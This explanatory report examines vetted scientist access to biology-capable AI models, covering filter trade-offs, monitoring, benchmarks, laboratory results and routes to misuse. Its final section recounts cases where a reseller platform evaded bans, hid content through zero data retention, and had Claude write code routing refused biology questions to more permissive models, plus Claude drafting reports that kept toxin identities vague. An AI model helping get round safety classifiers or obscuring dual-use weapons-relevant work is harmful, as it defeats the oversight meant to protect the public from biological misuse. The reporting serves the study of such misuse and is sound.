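A dishonest user would probably disguise harmful work, for example as vaccine research, and the model would have only the user's words to go on. The arrangement therefore depends on the review of the customer and on the customer's own choice of staff. OpenAI's internal safety group approved the plan and found that it reduced the risk sufficiently. The system card gives no figures on how often the review admits the wrong applicant or how quickly the monitoring detects misuse, so outsiders can't really test that judgement.

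### Why not block suspicious requests anyway?

Keeping automatic blocking as an extra safeguard after users are vetted has a drawback: harmful requests are probably very rare among vetted scientists, and even a good filter makes a lot of mistakes when it is looking for something rare.

In a hypothetical example, approved users send 10,000 requests a day and one request in 100,000 is harmful, so a harmful request arrives every ten days on average. A filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would still flag about 100 harmless requests a day.

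- The filter catches 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 harmful requests a day, or about one every ten days.
- It wrongly flags 1% of roughly 10,000 harmless requests, which is about 100 a day.
- Dividing 100 by 0.099 gives about 1,000 false alarms for each real catch.

A request flagged by this filter has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The chance is low because there are so many harmless requests that 1% of them far outnumber the harmful ones, not because the filter is badly made.

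The result depends heavily on the assumptions, so it helps to change them one at a time:

| Invented case | Real catches | False alarms a day | False alarms per real catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | One every 10 days | 100 | About 1,000 |
| The filter wrongly flags only 0.1% | One every 10 days | 10 | About 100 |
| The filter wrongly flags 10% | One every 10 days | 1,000 | About 10,000 |
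| Only one request in a million is harmful | One every 100 days | 100 | About 10,000 |

The third case may be closer to reality for vetted biologists, because their routine questions about pathogens look much more like the requests the filter is meant to catch than the average person's questions do. In the last case, the review works well, so fewer requests are harmful and each alarm is even more likely to be false.

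If every flag blocked an answer, about 100 honest requests a day would fail in the original example, and scientists would soon be no better off than with the public model. If a flag only sends the exchange to a reviewer, scientists can keep working. Reviewing 100 flags at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, which two full-time reviewers could manage in a day.

A reviewer can also use information that a filter looking at a single request doesn't have, such as the customer's approved purpose. A question about how a mutation affects a vaccine looks normal from a laboratory approved to study vaccine escape, but if a company approved for cancer research asks it, the reviewer might need to call the company. OpenAI says its reviewers consider how risky the activity is and whether it fits the customer's approved purpose.

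But the reviewer sees a request only after the model has responded. In the example, 36 or 37 harmful requests get through the vetting each year, and a blocking filter would stop nearly all of them. Without the filter, the user gets an answer to every harmful request the model fails to refuse, and still has it after the account is closed. How much this matters depends on what the user wanted. Serious laboratory work usually takes many steps over weeks or months, so a review after two days could still interrupt a project near its start. It would be too late if the user was missing only one piece of information and a single answer supplied it.

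One possible compromise is a filter that blocks only requests it classifies as almost certainly harmful and sends the rest to a reviewer. It would miss more harmful requests than the filter in the example but block far fewer legitimate ones. OpenAI decided against any automatic blocking of this kind for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and the system card doesn't explain why the company rejected a partial version.

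### Monitoring, and how an agency can lose access

OpenAI still uses automated classifiers with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but they raise alerts about answers rather than block them. OpenAI combines their output with patterns in how an account or organisation behaves, information from the customer and, "where available", review by specialists. It looks for weapons work, hacking, unauthorised access, and use that doesn't fit the approved purpose.

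It also looks for problems unrelated to dangerous questions. A laboratory could get into trouble for leaving a security weakness unrepaired or failing to maintain its access controls. A change in its users, such as opening the model to a second department, could also attract attention. A university can't assume that one approval covers all its laboratories, and the same caution seems wise for a government department with several agencies.

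When OpenAI finds a problem, it can increase monitoring, ask the customer for information, require a fix, narrow the access or revoke it. This range allows a proportionate response, since a health agency that forgot to remove a former employee's access shouldn't have to lose the model altogether. But OpenAI hasn't published which problems lead to which response, and it isn't obliged to try the milder ones first.

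OpenAI says its review process depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information the company can see. This creates a conflict for biodefense agencies, which may want OpenAI to see as little of their work as possible. Some business customers of AI companies have zero data retention, under which the company doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI warns that approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't switch it on automatically. If an agency did get it, specialists would have much less to review afterwards, and that review is the main check left once nobody is blocking answers.

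### What changed with GPT-Rosalind-6

The June decision not to block answers concerns GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and may not apply unchanged to GPT-Rosalind-6, the October model that OpenAI offers to customers as "GPT-6 Rosalind Research". Each tier now has its own biological safeguards, and OpenAI has become stricter about who can use the newest model.

Only a limited set of organisations in the Research tier can use GPT-Rosalind-6. Discovery customers stay on version 5.5, with safeguards designed for their tier. In Enterprise workspaces, the new model is off by default during a two-week preview, even if the organisation has Research approval. An administrator has to turn it on for approved users. API access needs separate approval, even for organisations approved to use an older Rosalind model through the API.

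These rules narrow OpenAI's September promise to provide the latest models to all eligible organisations, and they reduce the risk that came with it. They also create more administrative work for agencies. A laboratory that already uses Discovery can't simply switch to the better model when an outbreak begins.

Discovery also comes with "stricter monitoring than Research", even though its users have the weaker model. This is probably because OpenAI checks Research organisations more thoroughly before it lets them in, and so sees less need to monitor them afterwards. OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether the Discovery safeguards include automatic blocking.

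### Uses that remain off limits

Even for approved customers, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses to help with biological weapons and keeps the limits on hacking that OpenAI built into GPT-5.5. Customers also can't use the model for work outside their approved purpose, even if that work is harmless.

OpenAI bans dangerous gain-of-function research as defined in Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and much of it is harmless. The order's definition covers research on infectious agents and toxins that makes them more harmful or more transmissible and could have significant consequences for society. It includes work that weakens a vaccine's protection, makes an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect, changes which species it can infect, or recreates an extinct agent. Work that achieves such a result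 counts even if the result was unintended.

OpenAI's exclusion is also broad. It covers designing, planning, optimising and troubleshooting such research as well as carrying it out, so a laboratory can't use the model to plan an experiment and then run the experiment without it.

The outbreak team should be able to compare the genomes of viruses from its patients, because this doesn't make any virus more dangerous. But suppose the comparison suggests that one mutation weakens vaccine protection, and the team wants to confirm this by putting the mutation into a laboratory strain. That experiment might fall under the definition, depending on the virus and how serious the consequences could be, and careful reviewers could disagree about it. Some vaccine developers also want to know how a virus might evade their vaccine before it does so in nature, and part of that work may be off limits too.

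The exclusion is also tied to any US government framework that replaces the order, so an international partner such as CEPI has to work with a definition that only the United States can change.

OpenAI also bars customers with API access from building GPT-Rosalind into products for outside users, though they can build it into internal tools. This could affect the developers in Rosalind Biodefense, which aims to help them create products that protect the public. Fourth Eon, for instance, builds screening systems for other laboratories and companies. OpenAI may well make exceptions for developers it sponsors, but none appear in its customer guide.

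### Anthropic's conditions for Mythos

Anthropic has published much less about how it chooses life scientists. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, the Life Sciences Verification Program was open only by invitation, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs, which cites Anthropic's system card. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, researchers could apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs them to the programme but doesn't set out the mission, governance or security standards they must meet. The programme may use tests like those Anthropic applied to the early exemptions from its classifiers.

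The programme ended an awkward period for Anthropic, which had been blocking life-science research in its most capable model while using Mythos to help produce the results in *Claude accelerates protein design*. Anthropic wrote at the time that opening access for scientists was one of its highest priorities.

An agency might not need Mythos for all its work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. Verification therefore makes little difference to scientific work in general, but it matters for the blocked subjects, which include many that are important to a biodefense laboratory. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

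By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. If the outbreak team used Mythos, this would include its questions and any unpublished genomes it submitted. Some agencies could accept this, but others might have a legal or security reason to refuse, particularly if the material concerned patients or a suspected attack.

Anthropic plans to offer a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards so that it wouldn't have to keep a copy of a customer's prompts and answers. The customer would store them on its own infrastructure, and automated monitoring would check them there. This could suit a national laboratory well. But the system wasn't yet available when Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2, and in its description, Anthropic doesn't specify what the monitor would send back to the company after finding something suspicious.

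Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is letting cybersecurity customers who already had zero data retention keep it with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar exception for life scientists, so a biodefense laboratory that can't leave its data with the company for 30 days may have to wait.

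## What are the models used for, and do they improve preparedness?

An agency that passes the review and accepts the data rules still needs tasks on which the model saves time. In its May announcement, OpenAI said it was especially interested in literature reviews, help with laboratory protocols, simulation, decision support and making incompatible datasets work together.

OpenAI calls its aim "defensive acceleration", meaning that frontier AI should give a real advantage to the people building society's defences. For preparedness, the result that matters is that a health agency detects an outbreak, makes a decision or delivers a vaccine sooner. A benchmark can show that a model answers biology questions well, and a laboratory experiment can show that its suggestions work on real molecules, but neither shows that an agency acted sooner.

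### Early warning

The team with the twenty virus samples could use GPT-Rosalind for much of its computer work. OpenAI has built one plugin that checks and analyses sequencing data and another that retrieves published evidence. In OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-Rosalind went through records of tumour DNA, identified recurring mutations, looked up the research on one of them and proposed follow-up work for a scientist to check. An outbreak team would want similar steps for a mutation in a virus.

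Computer analysis may account for only a small part of the delay in responding to an outbreak. Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient waits four days to see a doctor, the sample takes three days to reach the laboratory, sequencing takes two and analysis takes one. A model that does the analysis in an hour cuts the total from ten days to about nine. If cases double every seven days, a response that starts *d* days earlier faces 2^(−*d*/7) times as many cases, so saving one day means about 9% fewer cases when the response begins. A faster courier service that saves two days would mean about 18% fewer. Analysis is the bottleneck in some laboratories, but an agency should find out how long each of its own steps takes before it expects much from a model.

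A model could make a bigger difference by noticing a cluster that nobody was investigating. But automated warning is older than frontier models, and its record is mixed. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, but rated it only three out of five for seriousness. Human editors at ProMED, a disease-reporting network, posted a more detailed notice about half an hour later. Both alerts were early, but most governments still took weeks to act. By contrast, Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate doctor visits for flu-like illness, produced an estimate more than double the CDC's in the 2012–13 season.

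Today's models can read a clinical report far better than either of those systems could, but they still need the report. Detection can also depend heavily on equipment. Staff at BioWatch, the network of air samplers, collect filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has put the time from the release of a pathogen to its detection at 12 to 36 hours. A model can't shorten that without different hardware. BioWatch also produced 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014, none of which came from an attack, and a model might help experts work out whether a harmless natural relative of a dangerous microbe had set off the test.

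*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Belfer Center report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing biological monitoring. It discusses the infrastructure, financing and governance of a monitoring system as well as the technology. That scope seems right, since wastewater sampling also needs funding between outbreaks. Shankar Sundaram, who spoke for Livermore in OpenAI's announcement, is a contributing author.

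### Planning a response

During an outbreak, officials need to know how many hospital beds, tests and masks will be needed. An AI model can write the code for an epidemic simulation, run it under different policies and explain the results to someone who doesn't program. A small health department without a modeller could get a usable first draft of this analysis in an afternoon.

The draft simulation may still be badly wrong, because the effects of small differences in its assumptions grow quickly. If each patient infects 1.2 others on average, 100 cases lead to about 620 new cases in the tenth round of infection. At 1.4, the figure is about 2,900. Early in an outbreak, epidemiologists often can't tell from the data which value is right, and a better-written simulation won't change that. To narrow the range, they have to trace contacts and test people who feel well. Officials then have to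 decide whether closing schools is worth it, which depends partly on what the public will accept.

OpenAI's suggestion of trying models in exercises first makes sense here. An exercise can show whether officials notice an unreasonable assumption in a well-written plan, and a mistake won't harm anyone's health.

### Designing vaccines and drugs

Livermore was using AI to design countermeasures well before its collaboration with OpenAI. In work published in *Nature* in 2024, its scientists and their partners started from a COVID-19 antibody that had lost much of its potency against the Omicron variant. They used simulations and machine learning to select 376 of more than 10^17 possible versions for laboratory testing, and some of these restored the potency.

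The existing system could already do this, so it sets a demanding baseline for judging what GPT-Rosalind or another frontier model would add. A useful measure would be whether the new model helps Livermore reach an equally good candidate with fewer experiments or in less time. Scientists would still have to make the molecule and test it in cells and animals.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's protein-engineering platform would use GPT-Rosalind for a narrower task, helping to decide which altered enzymes to test. An enzyme can serve as a treatment if, for instance, it breaks down a poison in the body. Changing a few of its building blocks may make it work better, but most changes do nothing useful or ruin it, so a good ranking of the candidates prevents many failed experiments. The laboratory still has to make the promising versions and measure what they do.

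CEPI's speed depends heavily on what is ready before an outbreak. Uganda has had two recent outbreaks of Sudan virus, a relative of the Bundibugyo strain that CEPI faced in May 2026. In 2022, according to the World Health Organization, the first candidate vaccine doses arrived 79 days after Uganda declared the outbreak, too late for a trial among patients' contacts. In 2025, with doses and a trial plan already prepared, researchers began a trial four days after the declaration.

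GPT-Rosalind may therefore be more useful to CEPI between outbreaks than during them. It could help compare vaccine designs for viruses that have no licensed vaccine, so that CEPI can fund the best ones and stockpile doses. During an outbreak, it could still help staff read new trial data or spot a weakness in a vaccine candidate. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which of these jobs CEPI had in mind for the Ebola outbreak.

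### Diagnostics and synthesis screening

Many laboratory tests look for a few short stretches of a virus's genome. If the virus mutates there, the test can miss it. A model can compare new genomes with those stretches, flag a mismatch and suggest a replacement. The outbreak team wanted this information, among other things.

The CDC's first COVID-19 test shows the limits of this kind of help. In February 2020 the agency sent state laboratories kits that gave unreliable results. CDC scientists later traced the problem to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. A model that checked the design might have caught the flaw, but it couldn't have detected the contamination. Even with a good design, a laboratory has to try the test on real samples, a manufacturer has to make it consistently, and regulators have to authorise it.

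Screening DNA synthesis orders is closer to pure information work, so Fourth Eon may have one of the better uses for a language model. According to Gary Abel's statement, its system analyses a sequence and generates a detailed threat assessment. GPT-Rosalind could plausibly find the relevant studies and explain what an unfamiliar sequence probably does. A reviewer at the DNA synthesis company then has to contact the customer and decide whether to fill the order.

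To judge the benefit, a DNA company would need to know how many dangerous orders the system catches and how many legitimate ones it delays, compared with the company's current software. Abel's statement doesn't include these figures. The system also helps only if companies install it and act on its warnings, and it can't stop orders placed with suppliers that don't screen.

### What the benchmarks measure

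The most relevant benchmark in OpenAI's June material is LabWorkBench, which tests whether a model can link a change in a laboratory procedure to its effect on the result. The specialised model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of correct answers, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 made about a sixth fewer mistakes but still got more than a third of the questions wrong. An experienced scientist could work with that error rate, but someone who can't recognise a bad suggestion might waste a week on it.

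The questions come from proprietary data, so GPT-Rosalind-5.5 probably hadn't seen the answers in training, but this also makes the result hard for outsiders to check. R&D World asked OpenAI's researchers whether the people who graded its benchmarks were independent and whether other groups could reproduce the scores. On LifeSciBench, a broader test judged by outside experts, GPT-Rosalind came first, ahead of Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, noted that the ranking left out Anthropic's models, so it does little to help a laboratory choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

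GPT-Rosalind also used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on the genomics test, where accuracy barely improved. For a public laboratory that pays by usage, this saving could be worth more than the extra percentage point of accuracy.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did much worse at designing DNA. OpenAI asked it to write sequences that would attach strongly to 11 proteins that switch genes on and off, with 50 starting sequences for each protein, for a total of 550 tasks. Other software scored its answers against those from Ledidi, a simple and freely available design program. OpenAI had set the threshold for significant ability at beating Ledidi 80% of the time, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell "significantly below" that.

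Ledidi didn't necessarily win most of the contests, since a model could win 55% of them and still fall far short of 80%. But an agency that needs this kind of sequence should probably use a specialised program, perhaps with GPT-Rosalind to run it and explain the output. The result is weak evidence against Fourth Eon's project, which needs a model to interpret DNA sequences rather than invent them.

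OpenAI's October card for GPT-Rosalind-6 again covers medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research. It has no separate section for LabWorkBench or DNA design, so it is hard to track the most interesting strength and the clearest weakness across versions.

A week later, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which tests more ordinary laboratory skills through 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because many tests use charts and images that scientists had already selected for publication, while everyday work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. That is a fair criticism of many biology benchmarks, and an outbreak laboratory's data will usually be even messier.

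### Results from the laboratory

OpenAI published stronger evidence on 24 November. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests of proteins that a general-purpose model had helped design. The main experiment tested whether GPT-6.2 could design minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. A minibinder that attaches to the right part of a virus might stop it from entering cells, and one that recognises a viral protein might work in a diagnostic test.

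GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structure of each target and designed a shape to fit it, using reasoning and ordinary computer code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences, which determine how a protein folds, and selected the candidates. OpenAI's partner company, Onava, made and tested the proteins. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

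Results behind that average differed widely between the five targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report by oaoage, gives the number of successes for each target, and just over half were for a single one. Suppose that Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, about 64, and that every design for a given target had the same independent chance *p* of binding. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would then need to test *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) designs.

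| Target | Designs that bound | Designs needed for a 95% chance of one success, if Onava tested 64 per target |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | About 10 |
| VEGF-A | 8 | About 23 |
| PD-L1 | 5 | About 38 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | About 63 |
| TrkA | 1 | About 190 |

A laboratory could test ten designs in a modest experiment, but testing 190 would be a serious project. The TrkA estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only one success. An agency facing a new pathogen wouldn't know in advance which kind of target it had.

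The tests also included redesigns of proteins that already bound their targets, and these unsurprisingly succeeded much more often. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) and 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments bound their target. This may be the more useful skill for biodefense, because adapting an existing antibody to a new variant is the kind of work Livermore did for Omicron.

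The 10.9% rate is lower than the 19% that RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reached in its original 2023 paper, and 凤凰网 emphasised the gap. OpenAI acknowledged it but replied that the rate depends on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as binding. That is reasonable, and it applies to every comparison of this kind. Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, reported rates of 36–88% for minibinders from its own specialised model, but only one of its five targets, PD-L1, was also in OpenAI's test. A fair comparison would use the same targets, filters and laboratory test.

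On a computer benchmark for building a protein around a fixed structural feature, an internal OpenAI model scored 43.7% and RFdiffusion scored 27.8%. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Another computer test, ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, is close to what the Applied Physics Laboratory needs for its enzymes. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 on it, and the older GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. According to oaoage, OpenAI cautioned that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

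In Anthropic's August experiment, the model did more of the work. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reported that Claude designed binders by itself and succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Claude ran open-source design software, so its role was closer to that of a skilled operator than a new design program. Anthropic also tested 233 of the binders on the mouse version of their target, and 130 bound to that too, which is useful because a drug that works only on the human protein is hard to test in ordinary laboratory mice.

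OpenAI's earlier work with Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated laboratories, was on protein production. In results from February 2026, GPT-5 proposed recipes for making a protein without living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost fell about 40%, from a previous best of $698 a gram to $422. People still handled the reagents and supervised the equipment. The experiment used one easily measured fluorescent protein, and the same recipe may not suit a vaccine ingredient. But it is good evidence that a model can improve a real process when a laboratory can test its proposals quickly and cheaply.

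These experiments support the claim that frontier models can help with the early design of countermeasures. They are weaker evidence for vetted access to GPT-Rosalind, because OpenAI ran them with general-purpose models. The five minibinder targets were also human proteins rather than pathogen proteins. Even when a protein binds to its target, researchers still have to show that it doesn't bind to anything else in the body, remains stable in storage, has the intended effect and is safe.

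### Has any agency acted sooner?

OpenAI's May announcement gives no example of an agency detecting an outbreak, making a decision or delivering a countermeasure sooner because of GPT-Rosalind. It was too early for one, because OpenAI was only then extending access and its partners' projects were still plans.

CEPI's work could provide an unusually clear test of whether the models improve preparedness, because an outbreak leaves a dated record. CEPI could publish when it shortlisted vaccine candidates, what the model contributed, and whether staff would have reached the same shortlist without it. Evidence that the model helped CEPI drop a poor candidate two weeks sooner would be enough, but usage figures or staff opinions that it was helpful would not.

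Agencies could also test early warning on past outbreaks instead of waiting for the next emergency. They could give a model the data from an outbreak one day at a time and compare the date of its first warning with the date staff noticed. The model's training data may include accounts of the outbreak, so the agency would need a recent or unpublished one. It would also have to run the model on months without an outbreak to count false alarms, because a system that gave a warning every day would detect every outbreak early.

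A better trial would divide similar tasks among staff working alone, staff with a public model and staff with GPT-Rosalind. The case for vetted access depends on how the two models compare. If the public model does nearly as well as GPT-Rosalind, the agency could skip the application, monitoring and extra security work.

### What a faster design can't speed up

Designing a vaccine can take up only a small part of its development time. Chinese scientists released the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the NIH settled on their vaccine's sequence within two days.

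| Stage of Moderna's first COVID-19 vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine sequence | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing the first trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials, up to the start of the large one | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial and emergency authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

A model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. After those 342 days, hundreds of millions of people still had to wait for factories to make their doses.

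This example somewhat understates how much time AI could save. The design took two days because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine needed to imitate. Without that earlier research, finding a good design could take much longer, and a model could save more time. OpenAI estimates that ordinary drugs take roughly 10 to 15 years to get from identifying a target to American approval. Researchers spend some of those years searching for a molecule.

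The best argument for acceleration is that better candidates would fail less often. If one candidate in ten passes all its trials, a developer needs ten attempts on average for each success. At a pass rate of 15%, the average falls below seven. Avoiding three failed programmes would save far more than faster design work. But showing that candidates fail less often requires results from human trials, which are much further removed from what the benchmarks measure than the laboratory tests were.

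A model can help with some of the administrative work around a trial, such as drafting documents, finding suitable sites and checking data for errors. It can't shorten the time the body needs to develop immunity or the follow-up period needed to collect safety data.

A loss of funding can also stop a promising candidate. In August 2025 the US health department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA is probably the vaccine technology that benefits most from quick design, because a manufacturer can switch to a new sequence without rebuilding its whole process. AI might therefore speed up the design of mRNA vaccines while the US government, their most important public customer, is funding less of their development.

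Staffing may be the tightest limit. In March 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 10,000 jobs, roughly 2,400 of them at the CDC. In its 2026 budget request, the White House proposed ending the programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies and the CDC's preparedness funding, arguing that states could do the work better. Congress kept funding both, but a state health department can't easily hire an epidemiologist on a grant that the White House has just tried to abolish.

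The US government has since become more worried about biological threats. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts to the responsible departments, amid fears that AI could enable an attack. New funding may restore a programme fairly quickly but may not bring back the experienced staff who left.

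A short-staffed agency has the most to gain from a model that does a week of analysis in an hour, but it also has the fewest people to check the results. In a county with one epidemiologist, a model that flags twenty possible disease clusters a day could leave her less time for the phone calls that establish whether any are real.

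## Could vetted access itself lead to misuse?

A model that refuses fewer questions is useful to honest scientists, but also to a dishonest one who gets past the review. Misuse could happen in four main ways:

- A scientist at an approved institution decides to do harm.
- An outsider steals an approved account or sets up a false organisation.
- An approved project drifts into dangerous work.
- A state's defensive programme turns into preparation for attack.

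There is very little direct evidence about any of these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of its biological cases involved Mythos, but Anthropic announced its verification programme for life scientists only in September, so the report could hardly have covered misuse of it. Most of the evidence comes from older incidents, misuse of public models, and tests.

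### An insider at an approved institution

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

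As part of its case, the FBI genetically matched the spores to a flask in Ivins's charge. The National Academies reviewed the science at the FBI's request and found in 2011 that the match was weaker than the government had suggested. It was consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it, and the panel thought science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The panel didn't review the rest of the investigation and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

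If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, almost any review would have approved the attacker. He had worked for about two decades at a real laboratory with a clearly defensive mission. He also didn't use AI, and an expert who already has the material and the training probably gains little from asking a model about his own subject.

A model could help an insider more if he has some of the necessary skills but lacks others. He might otherwise have to ask a colleague in another department, who could wonder why he wanted to know. If he asked GPT-Rosalind or Mythos instead, the company's monitoring would have to detect the suspicious question.

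A programme can also become riskier as it approves more users, even if the review stays as good as it was. Suppose, as a pure guess, that one approved scientist in 100,000 would misuse the model. The chance of having at least one such person is then about 5% among 5,000 users (1 − 0.99999^5,000) and about 39% among 50,000. The chance of an attack is lower, because most of these people would fail or give up. The added risk from more users is one reason for OpenAI's rule that customers limit access to staff who need it.

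### Stolen accounts and false organisations

A thief who takes over an approved account doesn't have to pass a review. Anthropic describes criminals, probably linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole companies' API keys for AI services (the codes that let software use a paid account). They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That key belonged to an ordinary account, but a thief who stole a biology laboratory's key would get the laboratory's permissions.

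Fake accounts are common too. Anthropic attributes one group of nearly 5,000 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers. Fraud on that scale is possible when opening an account takes little more than an email address and a payment card. It would be much harder in a programme that checks each institution, although an attacker might need only one convincing fake organisation.

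Suppliers of microbes faced this problem before AI companies did. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. The supplier sent them and became suspicious only when Harris called to ask why the delivery was taking so long. Police later found the vials unopened in his car. Congress responded with stricter rules on transfers of dangerous pathogens. An AI company can't take back an answer the way a supplier might be able to recover a vial.

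### Approved work that changes direction

Research can become dangerous without anyone intending it. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile for pest control reported that they had unexpectedly produced a mouse virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. The virus didn't infect people, but the result alarmed biosecurity experts because the project had looked harmless when it began.

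A vetted project could gradually move beyond its approved purpose. A laboratory with approval to study how a virus responds to a vaccine might start studying which mutations make the vaccine less effective, and then combinations of mutations that nobody has seen in nature. Because each question follows sensibly from the last, a reviewer who compares each request only with the previous one, rather than with the approved purpose, might never object.

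Misuse is particularly hard to tell from legitimate use in threat assessment, which OpenAI lists among the approved uses for government customers. Threat assessment involves asking what an attacker could do, so a defence laboratory may have a good reason to ask questions that would look alarming from almost anyone else.

### When a state's defence turns into offence

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention uses this test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of banned microbes.

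The treaty allows a laboratory to keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it prohibits a government from making tonnes of it, because that is far more than any vaccine programme could use. Because the rule depends on purpose, it also covers agents nobody had imagined when diplomats wrote the treaty. Article I separately bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

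Outsiders can't easily tell what biological research is for, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, since negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the convention, much of it through an organisation called Biopreparat. As Anthropic points out, most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real aim only after promotion to an inner circle. If an AI company had interviewed the scientists outside that circle, they would have sincerely given reassuring answers because they didn't know the programme's purpose.

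Democracies have also had disputes over the line between defensive and offensive work. In September 2001, American newspapers reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it would behave. US officials called the work defensive. Some arms-control specialists replied that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention makes an allowance for protective work with microbes and toxins but not with delivery devices.

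AI makes the purpose test harder to apply. How much of a microbe a country has is one of the best clues to what the country is doing with it, but a conversation with a model involves no comparable amount to measure. An answer about how a virus escapes a vaccine is the same whether the reader wants to update the vaccine or defeat it.

OpenAI is poorly placed to judge a government's motives. Its ban on dangerous gain-of-function research partly avoids this problem because it depends mainly on what the work could produce. Some vaccine research could therefore be lawful under the treaty and still break OpenAI's terms.

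### The five cases of September 2026

The biological section of Anthropic's September report shows how hard this judgement is. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries.

| Research | User | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Virologists using a platform that resold access to dozens of researchers; the work was planned for a military institute | A classifier blocked help with the grant application; Claude later helped edit the group's research write-ups |
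| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution, in a country Anthropic doesn't serve | Helped with planning, analysis and editing for several weeks, but only on two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade immunity | A customer of another reseller, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
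| Venom molecules, as possible painkillers and antidepressants | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue of molecules and a system for designing new ones |
| Redesigned toxins, mostly presented as medical research | A researcher in a national public programme | Helped with the designs and wrote progress reports that kept the identities of the toxins vague |

The chikungunya case began when a classifier blocked the grant application in May. Because of the military connection, Anthropic's staff investigated further and found the platform behind the application. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. Some biodefense agencies would like zero data retention for legitimate reasons.

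Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer also changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

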